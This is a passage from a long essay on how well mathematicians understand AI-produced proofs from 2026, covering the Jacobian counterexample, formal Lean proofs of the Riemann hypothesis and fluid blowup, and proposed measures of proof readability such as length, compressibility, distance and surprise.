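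The five presumably saw the proof before the announcement, so they probably needed more than a day. Even so, people understood this proof faster than any other AI proof of the year. The argument was short enough to read, and people already knew the mathematics it drew on. In June an OpenAI employee used an AI system to formalize it, along with much of the number theory it depends on, in about 1.2 million lines of Lean. The formal version mainly added certainty, since people already understood the proof by then.

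### Three points that land in one place

A polynomial in one variable with the same non-zero slope everywhere is a straight line, and we can always undo it. For example, if y = 2x + 3, then x = (y − 3)/2. The Jacobian conjecture extended this to polynomial maps in several variables, with the Jacobian determinant in place of the slope. The size of this determinant measures how much a map stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant was the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map would undo the first, so two different points could never land in the same place.

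Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on 20 July that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints the map. If u stands for 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, u is −1/2, and the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points.

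Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used Isabelle, a proof assistant unrelated to Lean, to confirm the result on the day it was announced. Others did the same in Lean, so mathematicians were certain of the result within hours. A patient reader can also check the three points by hand, but doing so doesn't show where the map came from.

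Tao's explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), appeared the next day. Weinreich objects that it reports AI-generated thoughts. He also notes that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many of them written with AI. The two-variable case, which the counterexample does not settle, is a harder test of people's understanding than writing follow-up papers. Someone who knew why a counterexample exists in three variables would have a good start on deciding whether one exists in two.

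Understanding the proofs didn't always go so smoothly. On 6 August Tao posted *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026), a partial explanation of a counterexample to the HRT conjecture, which concerns copies of a function shifted in time and frequency.

### Ten formal proofs and a dispute over one

On 1 August OpenAI published formal proofs of ten results, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. The company said the computing cost less than 2,000 dollars per problem. Kallel and El Louadi counted 20.6 megabytes of proof and 55.6 kilobytes of formal statements in the files, a ratio of 379 to 1. Someone checking whether the formal statements express the intended results has to read the statements but not the proofs.

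Those statements are short but hard to judge because they rely on 218 custom definitions. Some are much harder to judge than others. The statement about a class of groups called non-sofic uses three definitions of its own, while the one about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, uses 40, including its own version of a Turing machine. OpenAI recorded the whole collection as "agent-reviewed", so its records don't show that any human expert compared the definitions with their usual meanings.

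One of the ten results is a counterexample to Alain Connes's conjecture that mathematicians can recover certain infinite groups from an algebra associated with them. The conjecture applies only to groups with infinite conjugacy classes, which means that every element h except the identity has infinitely many conjugates g⁻¹hg, where g is any element of the group. One such group consists of the rearrangements of an endless row of cards that move only finitely many cards. The conjugates of "swap cards 1 and 2" include every other swap of two cards, so there are infinitely many. In a group where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, g⁻¹hg is always h, so each element has just one conjugate and the condition fails.

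Within a day of the release, a critique argued that OpenAI's groups fail this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it. Others pointed out an apparent error in the critique and doubted that its author's institution existed or that a person had written it. Some decided the matter for themselves by asking language models. As of 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had published a judgement on the 223-line formal statement.

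According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the condition about conjugacy classes and defines it in the standard way. If that is right, a kernel that accepts the proof has already confirmed that the groups satisfy the condition. Kallel and El Louadi don't pursue this objection to the critique. To answer it, a doubter would have to show that the kernel or some other definition is wrong, and they mention one definition that might be. Another condition in the conjecture, property (T), refers to all spaces of a certain kind, but the file considers only those at one level of Lean's hierarchy of types. An expert would have to judge whether this matters.

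Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with the unit distance result, where five named people took responsibility for an explanation. As they acknowledge, they have only two cases, both from one company. The subjects also differ in difficulty. Even if the dispute were settled and the counterexample found correct, mathematicians would still need somebody to explain why it works.

### An explanation over the telephone

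The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move, and the Euler equations do the same for fluids without internal friction. For a long time nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could blow up, meaning develop infinite speeds or other singular behaviour in a finite time.

Engineers didn't need the answer, because they already know from experience what their simulations can do. Mathematicians mainly hoped to learn new methods from searching for it. Tao (2026) warned on 3 September that a mostly AI-generated solution could settle the question in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances", which would be a case of forgone understanding.

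Five days later he praised such a result. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, had proved blowup for the Euler equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and had a formal proof in Lean. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao by telephone, and Tao (2026) described the strategy in a paragraph. The proof starts with a large, slow flow and adds small ripples in one place. The flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, but the ripples barely affect it. Once the ripples dominate, they amplify a new set of finer ripples in the same way. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

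OpenAI announced its own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had formalized all of it in Lean. But according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that OpenAI's formal proof doesn't correspond to its written one. Anyone who studied the written proof would therefore have learned an argument that no proof checker had verified.

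In November Alpöge took part in three more results, which Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed in order of how well people had digested them:

| Result | What readers had on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force | A human-readable proof and a formal one |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force | A clear strategy and a formal proof, but a paper that still needed proper writing |
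| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | A formal proof only |

The same mathematician worked on all three, each time with a great deal of help from AI, so neither the person nor the use of AI explains the differences. Mathematicians had studied blowup for years and had a good idea of how a proof might go. The Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the expected routes. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Effort also went into making the Euler proof readable.

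So far, the September results don't seem to have contaminated the problem in the way Tao feared. Within eleven weeks, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu removed the outside force from the Euler result and wrote a proof that people can read. But two of the three also produced the September proof, so this doesn't show whether newcomers still find the subject worth entering.

### Hundreds of results at once

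In October OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of which, according to Torres, came from a single prompt. If each needed five experts, as the unit distance result did, there would be 1,885 expert roles to fill. On 12 November Buzzard wrote that many of these results had not yet gone through even the standard tests for AI-written Lean code. McBurnett checked that all the formal proofs in the release were internally consistent, but says he didn't understand any of them.

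Famous results again got attention quickly. Late that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any program for 3-SAT, a basic type of logic puzzle, needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. Many theorems about hard problems assumed the hypothesis, so many researchers had a reason to study the refutation, and some posted simpler proofs within days. Most of the 377 results have no such audience, so if a backlog is growing, we should expect it among these rather than among the results that make the news.

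### Twelve days after the Riemann proof

The zeta function begins as a sum over the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a guide that an AI model wrote at Dunn's request, explains how Leonhard Euler rewrote the sum as a product with one factor for each prime. This is why the function carries information about primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex values of s and ask where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part of s is ½.

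AI had already produced a partial result in August 2026, when Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that slightly more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. The reference list of *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) includes a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement to 67.35% by Knausgård from October. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) gave another proof based on two older papers and asked whether somebody could have combined them 26 years earlier. The machine result, though surprising, was close to ideas that people already had. Parts of this work remain useful now that the full hypothesis is a theorem, because the two-thirds result also shows that these zeros are simple, meaning that none of them counts twice, which the hypothesis doesn't imply.

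The proof of the full hypothesis was published on 20 November as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge released no paper. He said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking. Landymore gives the real figure as 60,000 pages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checking program took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check the whole exported proof, which is about 62 gigabytes. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

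Statement fidelity was also much easier to judge than for the August proofs, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis and the proof used it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the theorem and its generalizations. In two of the generalizations, changing a single symbol from "less than" to "at most" would make the statement false, because some of the functions it covers have zeros with real part 0.

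Explanations followed faster than any human author could have written them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) links to a guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems. The guide had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a formal proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, about 1/220 the length of the original. By the end of the month McBurnett had listed a 45-page outline of this shorter proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, which Claude drafted under his direction.

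On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to hundreds of mathematicians in a crowded Cambridge lecture theatre (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The next day, Holtz (2026) offered a short derivation with one part missing in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*.

### How the proof works

The strategy starts from a weighted count of primes. Give every power of a prime p the weight log p, so that 8 gets log 2 and 9 gets log 3, and give every other number the weight 0. For a number y, multiply the weight of each n up to y by y/n − 1 and add up the results. The total is close to

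y log y − (1 + γ)y

where γ is about 0.577. Write G(y) for what remains when we subtract this from the total. At y = 10 the total is 9.114 and the formula gives 7.254, so G(10) is about 1.861. The remainder should stay near log 2π, which is 1.838, and at y = 10 it is off by only 0.023.

Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows like y^β. When all the zeros lie on the critical line, the waves together grow only like √y. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), gives the exact limit as (2 + γ − log 4π)√y, or about 0.046√y, which is 0.15 at y = 10. A zero with real part 0.6 would eventually exceed any such limit. At y = 10²⁰, y^0.6 is a hundred times √y.

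The proof rules out such a zero in three steps. The first step finds an upper bound for the prime sums. It combines G with similar sums for related functions and shows that, for arbitrarily large values of Y, the combination never rises much above √y when y is between Y and Y^1.5.

The second step shows that an upper bound is enough, without a lower one. A wave that swings far down must also swing far up, so a badly placed zero would push the sum above the bound. Each wave completes a cycle whenever y grows by a fixed factor, which is about 1.56 for the lowest zero. Between 10⁴ and 10⁶ that wave goes through about ten cycles, and later windows contain more. The sums enter the combination with positive weights, so the waves from a single zero can't cancel each other out. Therefore no zero lies to the right of the line.

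The last step uses a symmetry that Riemann knew. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second step rules out.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling. The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used to count solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times over at every solution, there are at most ten solutions. To test whether a polynomial vanishes several times over at a point, mathematicians differentiate it, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. In place of differentiation, the new proof uses theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function on one space into a symmetric function on another. It chains together about √y of them, or roughly a million for primes up to a trillion. It then needs several other large theories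 to control the result.

| Step | What it shows | Explanations by 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | The prime sums stay below about √y | Kernels accept it; the accounts by Rubinstein and Holtz leave it unproved |
| Waves | A zero to the right of the line would break the ceiling | Written out in ordinary mathematical terms |
| Symmetry | There are no zeros to the left either | Textbook material |

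Rubinstein reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses. The guide proves none of them outright, but it works through the simplest case in full. Holtz improves the second step by showing that an average of the prime sum at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on) is enough. Holtz also restates what remains of the first step as an estimate about a single space, which is the kind of reformulation canonicalization needs, but says the paper doesn't derive the bound.

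People can explain why the hypothesis would follow from the upper bound, but they still have to rely on the formal proof for why the primes satisfy that bound.

### Two readings of the same fortnight

Buzzard's remark that nobody knows why the theorem is true fits this gap. De Toffoli and Duede conclude more generally that the large number of formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof. They had raised the same concern in *After Math* (2026), after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when they asked whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go.

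McBurnett is hopeful about the same two weeks because AI helped with nearly every attempt to explain the proof. Within ten days of the announcement, the company Axiom also extended the method to similar functions for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems.

AI also helped people find the errors in a rival proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers reported problems within hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Number theorists could read Masullo's proof, though nobody could read the correct one. The checking was fast compared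 with that of John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. Nobody noticed the false step in Walter's argument until Axiom's agents tried to formalize the proof in 2026.

The hopeful reading is right about the speed, but it relies on shorter proofs, written accounts and extensions as signs of understanding. These used to be good signs because only someone who understood a proof could produce them. An AI system can now produce all of them, so they have the same weakness as the count of solved problems. Axiom's extension shows that the method is flexible, but not that anyone at Axiom could explain why the ceiling holds.

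### What a shorter proof and a guide are worth

Some of the shortening removed padding. Alpöge admitted letting the proof grow because he found big numbers funny, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Removing repeated or useless lines makes a proof easier to handle without anyone learning why it works.

Length is also a poor guide to readability. Sernau's group published two editions, and the one they call readable has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need 16 years to read the original, 104 days for the readable edition and 26 days for the compact edition. The two editions are the first versions of the proof that a person could feasibly read, although ten seconds is only enough to look at a line of Lean. People would probably understand more from the longer edition.

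Another problem with the guides is that they existed before anyone had properly understood them, since nobody absorbs 265 pages of new number theory in two days. Rubinstein presents the guide as a work in progress and an aid to studying the proof. AI-written descriptions may also be unreliable. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the 175,187 files, uses a classifier to assign each file to a field of mathematics, but a language model that reads the same file assigns the same field only about half the time.

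These aids can still save experts a great deal of work. Before 22 November, a specialist who wanted to help had 17 million lines to work through, but afterwards they could pick one of thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms and try to prove it. Naskręcki's atlas links each step to the lines of Lean where it occurs, so a reader who doubts the description can compare it with the checked version. In the backlog model, such tools reduce the hours each result requires, but experts still have to put in the hours that remain.

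What people can do without the machine would be better evidence of understanding. For example, a number theorist might explain at a blackboard why the ceiling holds, or notice an error that a colleague had deliberately put into the argument. Thorne's lecture comes closest to this. Tao's rule of thumb is that a result is ready to publish when somebody can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. For this proof, the talk would have to cover the ceiling as well as the two easier steps.

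Perhaps no single person will ever be able to give that talk. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. But Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, which compares how widely several proofs range across fields, reports that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, the people who could understand its parts already exist, and each may need to learn only a few unfamiliar pieces.

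It is too early to call the remaining gap in understanding a loss. Twelve referees worked for years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, and Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distil the ideas in this proof. They can also question its author, which Tao considers an advantage, although Alpöge said when he released the proof that he hadn't yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

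## Measuring how hard a proof is to understand from its text

Testing how well people understand a proof takes time and expert readers, while a program can score thousands of proofs quickly. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that need only the proof itself, such as its length, its distance from known proofs or the number of fields it draws on. If one of these measures tracked how well people understand proofs, mathematicians could use it to decide which machine proofs most urgently need an explanation.

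### Length

Two well-known proofs show that twice the sum 1 + 2 + … + n equals n(n + 1). One is to write the sum forwards, then backwards underneath, and add the columns. For n = 4, the four columns are 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 3 + 2 and 4 + 1, and each adds up to 5, so the total is 20. The other is to use induction, checking the smallest case and then showing by algebra that if the formula holds for one n, it holds for the next. Adding the columns shows where n(n + 1) comes from, whereas induction requires knowing the formula already.

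*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives Lean versions of both proofs, and which one is longer depends on which text we measure. As written, the induction takes 32 tokens (words and symbols) and the pairing takes 189, so by raw length the less explanatory proof looks much easier. But Lean does the algebra in the induction automatically and expands it into a longer object for the kernel to check, in which the induction has 862 steps and the pairing has 212.

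People can also shorten a proof without making it clearer. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) warns that scoring proofs by length may reward "golfing" (writing code in as few characters as possible), and that scoring them by number of lemmas may reward splitting a proof into pointless pieces.

### How far a proof shrinks

A proof may be long because the theorem is hard or because the author padded it. To tell these apart, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, had a language model shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the argument. They then calculated

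C = words in the original / words in the shortened version

If a 1,200-word proof shrinks to 400 words, C is 3 and most of the original was padding. If it shrinks only to 1,000 words, C is 1.2.

They tested 13 leading models and two weaker ones on 382 competition problems at high-school level. They compared two models on a problem only if both had solved it correctly, because wrong solutions often look elegant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the tightest proofs, with an average C of 1.43, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most padded, at 3.51. A proof with a C of 3.51 could lose 72% of its words. They measured four other qualities as well:

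| Quality | How they measured it | Highest-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational ease | A language model picks which of two proofs needs less calculation | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Cognitive simplicity | A language model picks which of two proofs is easier to follow | GPT-5.4 |
| Diversity | The variety of techniques across four solutions to one problem | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Adaptivity | How often the model succeeds with a technique the user asks for | GPT-5.6 Sol |

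Petrov and colleagues turned the comparisons into ratings. Apart from a correction for the order in which the judge reads the proofs, a model rated d points above another wins a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/400))

The best of the leading models scores only 242 points above the worst on cognitive simplicity, so it beats the worst about 65% of the time. The gap on conciseness is about 1,800 points, which means the best model wins 99% of the time. Adaptivity was strongly correlated with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.89), but the other qualities were only weakly correlated with it (0.2 to 0.4). A model that solves more problems therefore doesn't necessarily write proofs that are easier to read.

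Compressibility is only modestly better than word count at measuring how concise a proof is. Three of the researchers and an outside annotator compared pairs of proofs for conciseness by eye. Compressibility matched their judgements 60% of the time and word count 42%, while guessing would score roughly 50%. The annotators agreed with each other only 58% of the time, because proofs were wordy in different ways.

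They agreed far more often, 85% of the time, about which proof was more insightful. Insightfulness is the quality closest to understanding, and it was almost unrelated to conciseness. The sample was small, with 112 judgements for each quality, but it gives no reason to think that a more concise proof teaches readers more.

Models can also score higher on conciseness by omitting steps that the reader needs. When the researchers asked for the briefest possible proofs, the typical model gained 1,114 points for conciseness, but its accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points because of these omissions.

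### Repetition in formal proofs

Yu suggested that AI proofs may be hard to compress but gave no measurements. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives some for formal proofs, comparing about 26,000 proofs from 96 randomly chosen OpenAI projects with 143,000 from Mathlib.

A lemma shortens a proof only if the argument uses it enough. If an intermediate claim's proof has p steps and the argument uses the claim u times, naming it instead of repeating its proof makes the whole proof shorter when

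(u − 1) · p > u + 1

If a proof uses a ten-step claim three times, naming the claim avoids 20 repeated steps and adds 4. Naming a claim that is used only once saves no steps. In OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than they would be without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib and 26% in two human research projects.

Aryal also looked for repeated passages that would have been worth naming, whether or not the author had named them. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps when fully written out, and good naming would halve it, which is one bit of compression. If the author's claims shorten it to 707 steps, that is half a bit, or 50% of the possible compression. The share is 31% for OpenAI's proofs, 61% for the human research projects and 73% for Mathlib. Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which generate long, repetitive certificates. Among proofs without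 this automation, the share is 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

This suggests that the problem is the reverse of the one Yu describes. The AI proofs contain more removable repetition, which the systems that wrote them left in. But removing it would gain little, because naming every repeated passage worth naming would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 8% on average, compared with writing them out in full. The method also finds only exact repeats, so it misses a general lemma that an author applies to several different cases, which is the kind mathematicians value most.

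An intermediate claim that doesn't shorten a proof may still help a reader by marking a stage in the argument. Human authors also write claims of this kind, since about three quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib appear only once after their proof.

Compression is much greater across a whole library than within one proof. *Compression is all you need* (2026) compares the length of each Mathlib entry as written with its length after every defined term is replaced by its definition, until only basic symbols remain. An entry ten tokens longer than another typically expands into about 16 times as many basic symbols. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that AI systems should look for mathematics that compresses well, since people are most likely to be able to explain it. Zador holds that we feel we understand a theory when it is small enough to run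 in our heads. Both ideas are plausible, but the short form helps only readers who already know the definitions.

### Distance from known proofs

A machine proof that resembles a familiar one might be easier to follow. Nikolaou compared 19 measures of resemblance on proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof multiplies the known primes, adds 1 and takes the smallest prime factor of the result. Christian Goldbach's proof uses the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, no two of which share a prime factor, so each has a prime factor that the others lack. Hillel Furstenberg's proof defines a topology on the whole numbers and uses it to derive a contradiction.

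The measures fall into six families, each giving weight to different kinds of variation between proofs. The table shows how similar three proofs are to Euclid's, using one measure from each family. A score of 1 means identical.

| What the measure compares | Euclid rewritten | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edits that turn one proof into the other | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| How the conclusion connects to the lemmas | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
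| The library results behind each proof | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| The prime that each proof produces | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| How much one proof helps to compress the other | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| The simplifying steps that bring both to one form | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The distance between two proofs can be measured by comparing the library results they use. It equals 1 minus the fraction of results that appear in both proofs, out of all the different results used in either. If two proofs use six and eight results and share four, they use ten different results in total, so the distance is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. This measure ranks differences between proofs in the order most mathematicians would expect, whereas counting edits can't distinguish a rewrite from a new argument.

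In the row about primes, Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs both produce the missing prime 211 from the set 2, 3, 5 and 7, while Goldbach's produces 17. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs gave the same prime for all 1,024 sets that Nikolaou tried. This match depends on how one turns a topological lemma into a program, and another choice removes it completely. Still, it shows that two proofs can use very different concepts and have the same underlying computation.

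Nikolaou then repeated the exercise in Lean with 19 proofs of three theorems: the infinitude of primes, the irrationality of √2 and the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n. Comparing library results again gave the expected order for all three theorems, but the method failed on proofs that simply cite an existing theorem. One proof about primes cites Mathlib's own theorem, which Mathlib proves by Euclid's method. This proof scored 0.66 for similarity to Euclid's proof, lower than Goldbach's proof at 0.88, because Euclid's argument was inside the theorem it cited.

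No single number works in every case, so Nikolaou recommends reporting the first level at which two proofs agree, along with a distance at that level. At the strictest level, the proofs have the same formal text. Below that, they use the same cited results or the same computation, and at the loosest level they share only the theorem.

Nikolaou also suggests that a proof's distance from the nearest human proof could measure how comprehensible it is, but hasn't tested this. The labels "same", "similar" and "dissimilar" are Nikolaou's own judgement, although a questionnaire covering 51 pairs of proofs is ready for mathematicians to fill in.

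A more basic difficulty is that distance ignores much of what makes a proof readable. A good distance measure should give the same result when an author renames the variables or moves part of the argument into a lemma, and Nikolaou requires this. Two versions of Euclid's proof can therefore be at distance zero even when one has clear names and well-placed lemmas and the other is hard to follow. So a distance can show that a proof's ideas are unfamiliar, but not that its author has explained them badly. It may be more useful for finding a known proof to read alongside the machine's.

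### Surprise

Another approach estimates how unexpected a proof's steps are, given what mathematicians had already formalized. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) looks up the 32 earlier theorems in Mathlib with the most similar statements and estimates how likely a proof of the new theorem is to use each group of library results. The score is a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Before weighting, a group adds 0.69 if its probability is one half and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred.

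Three topologists judged which proof in each pair took the less standard route. The score agreed with their majority on 53 of 76 pairs, and the best language model agreed on 60. The score therefore partly captures how unusual a proof's route is, but Somani cautions that an unusual route may or may not explain anything.

Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, score each step of a proof in two ways. One asks how much shorter the step becomes when a prover rebuilds it from Mathlib and the earlier steps:

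rebuilding score = 1 − (length when rebuilt) / (original length)

The other is a statistical test of whether the step resembles those in some existing area of Mathlib. The smaller of the two scores, a, determines the step's surprise, −ln a. It can't fall below 1/501 because the prover is given 500 library results to choose from. The proof's score is e raised to the average surprise of its steps, with longer steps given more weight. Scores range from 1 for a completely predictable proof to 501 for a completely unpredictable one. A proof with two steps of equal length, one at each extreme, scores √501, or about 22.

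They applied this to Alpöge and Furman's August proof about two thirds of the zeta function's zeros. The proof scored 388. One inequality about matrices shrank from 150 units to 13, a rebuilding score of 0.91, but its resemblance score was only 0.048, so its surprise was 3.04. Alpöge and Furman had singled out the same inequality as the new idea in their proof, which is some evidence for the method.

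But there are several reasons to doubt the total of 388:

- Das and Banerjee didn't run a prover. They worked out the rebuilt lengths from the finished formal proof.
- An inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937 gets the maximum surprise, because Mathlib didn't contain it.
- A step that is already as short as possible can't shrink, so it also gets the maximum. One such step has only eight references and resembles existing mathematics perfectly.
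- Long steps dominate the average. The text gives 68,703 as the length of the longest step, but a table lists one of more than three billion.
- They scored only this proof, so there is no human proof to compare it with.

A measure of surprise can also measure house style. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's source code and found that it needed 7.00 bits to predict each token of OpenAI's code, against 5.15 for Mathlib code it hadn't seen. Names accounted for 76% of the difference. Code from human research projects took 6.67 bits per token, but the parts their authors had written for inclusion in Mathlib took 5.15. That drop probably reflects Mathlib's conventions more than any difference in the mathematics.

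### Spread across fields

Readers need some background in every field that a proof uses, so a proof that draws on many fields might be harder to follow. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to help compare five formal proofs. AI found the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force. People found the other three, which prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture on sets with few distinct sums.

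Zador's map divides mathematics into 35 fields, based on about 30,000 highly cited papers. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 of those fields. When one step uses another, the two belong to different fields 29% of the time. Both figures are the highest among the five proofs.

What the 12 means is less clear. Zador describes the measure as an "effective number of fields", which equals N if the steps are spread evenly over N fields and is smaller if they are spread unevenly. At least two standard formulas fit this description. If p stands for each field's share of the steps, they are

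- the entropy formula, exp(−Σ p ln p)
- the inverse Simpson formula, 1 / Σ p²

A proof with half its steps in one field and a quarter in each of two others has an effective number of fields of about 2.83 by the entropy formula and 2.67 by the inverse Simpson formula. Zador doesn't give a formula, and also says that the proof "has steps in" 12 fields, which could be a plain count. A plain count can be much higher than an effective number. A proof with 90% of its steps in one field and 1% in each of ten others has a plain count of 11, but an effective number of 1.74 by the entropy formula or 1.23 by the inverse Simpson formula.

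The sorting was also automatic and rough. It assigned each Lean file to one field based on the file's name and the names of the results inside it, or on the file name alone for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. Size may matter too, since a proof with far more files has more chances to touch another field, and a formal proof may have to include textbook material that Mathlib lacks.

Even an accurate count would not reliably show how hard a proof is to understand. A proof that uses one elementary fact from each of 12 fields may be easier to read than one that goes deep into a single field.

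### How the scores compare with readers

Only some of these measures have any check against people:

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Word count (Petrov and colleagues) | 42% on conciseness |
| Compressibility (Petrov and colleagues) | 60% on conciseness |
| A language model's choice of the easier proof (Petrov and colleagues) | 85% on cognitive simplicity |
| Unusual route (Somani) | 53 of 76 pairs |
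| Repetition (Aryal) | No comparison |
| Distance (Nikolaou) | No comparison yet |
| Proof perplexity (Das and Banerjee) | No comparison |
| Spread across fields (Zador) | No comparison |

A language model's judgments of which proof is easier to follow match people's opinions better than the formulas do. But that result comes from competition problems, and nobody knows whether it holds for research proofs. The studies also compared scores only with people's opinions. None checked whether a score predicts how well readers can explain a proof, find a mistake in it or use its method elsewhere.

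Such predictions could fail when a short proof relies on a theorem the reader doesn't know. One of Nikolaou's proofs that there are infinitely many primes takes 50 tokens, compared with 211 for Euclid's. It cites the theorem that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + …, taken over the primes, grows without limit. With finitely many primes, this sum would be finite, so there must be infinitely many. But the cited theorem depends on 16,247 definitions and results from the library, compared with 5,435 for Euclid's proof. Nikolaou's proof is easier if judged by length, but a reader who doesn't know the cited theorem learns much less from it than from Euclid's.

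Mathlib's reviewers have good reason to prefer such short proofs. *ProofJudge* (2026), which tests how well language models assess Lean code, describes a contributor who proved a result from scratch when Mathlib already contained it. The final version replaced the proof with one line citing the existing result. This makes the library easier to maintain, but anyone who wants to know why the result holds has to look up the cited lemma.

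Making a proof longer can also make it clearer. AlphaProof's choice to work modulo ab + 1 looked inexplicable until someone added the calculation that motivates it. A program that removes everything the logic doesn't need may delete that calculation.

The right amount of detail in a proof depends on the reader. Petrov and colleagues point out that experts can supply missing steps, while novices need to see them. The same proof may therefore be too detailed for a number theorist and too brief for a student, but a measure that uses only the text gives it the same score for both.

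## Measuring what readers and whole fields understand

Testing a proof's readers can show who has understood it, which a score computed from the proof's text can't do. Education researchers already test students this way, because lecturers spend much of their time presenting proofs and often don't know how much students take in. Research mathematicians are harder to test, and a whole field's understanding is even harder to measure.

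### Questions about one proof

Euclid's argument needs an extra idea to cover primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. For primes that leave remainder 3, such as 3, 7, 11 and 19, a simpler change is enough. If there were only finitely many of these, we could multiply all of them except 3 together, multiply the result by 4 and add 3 to get a number M. None of these primes would divide M, and M would be odd, so all its prime factors would leave remainder 1. A product of such primes also leaves remainder 1, but M leaves remainder 3, which is a contradiction.

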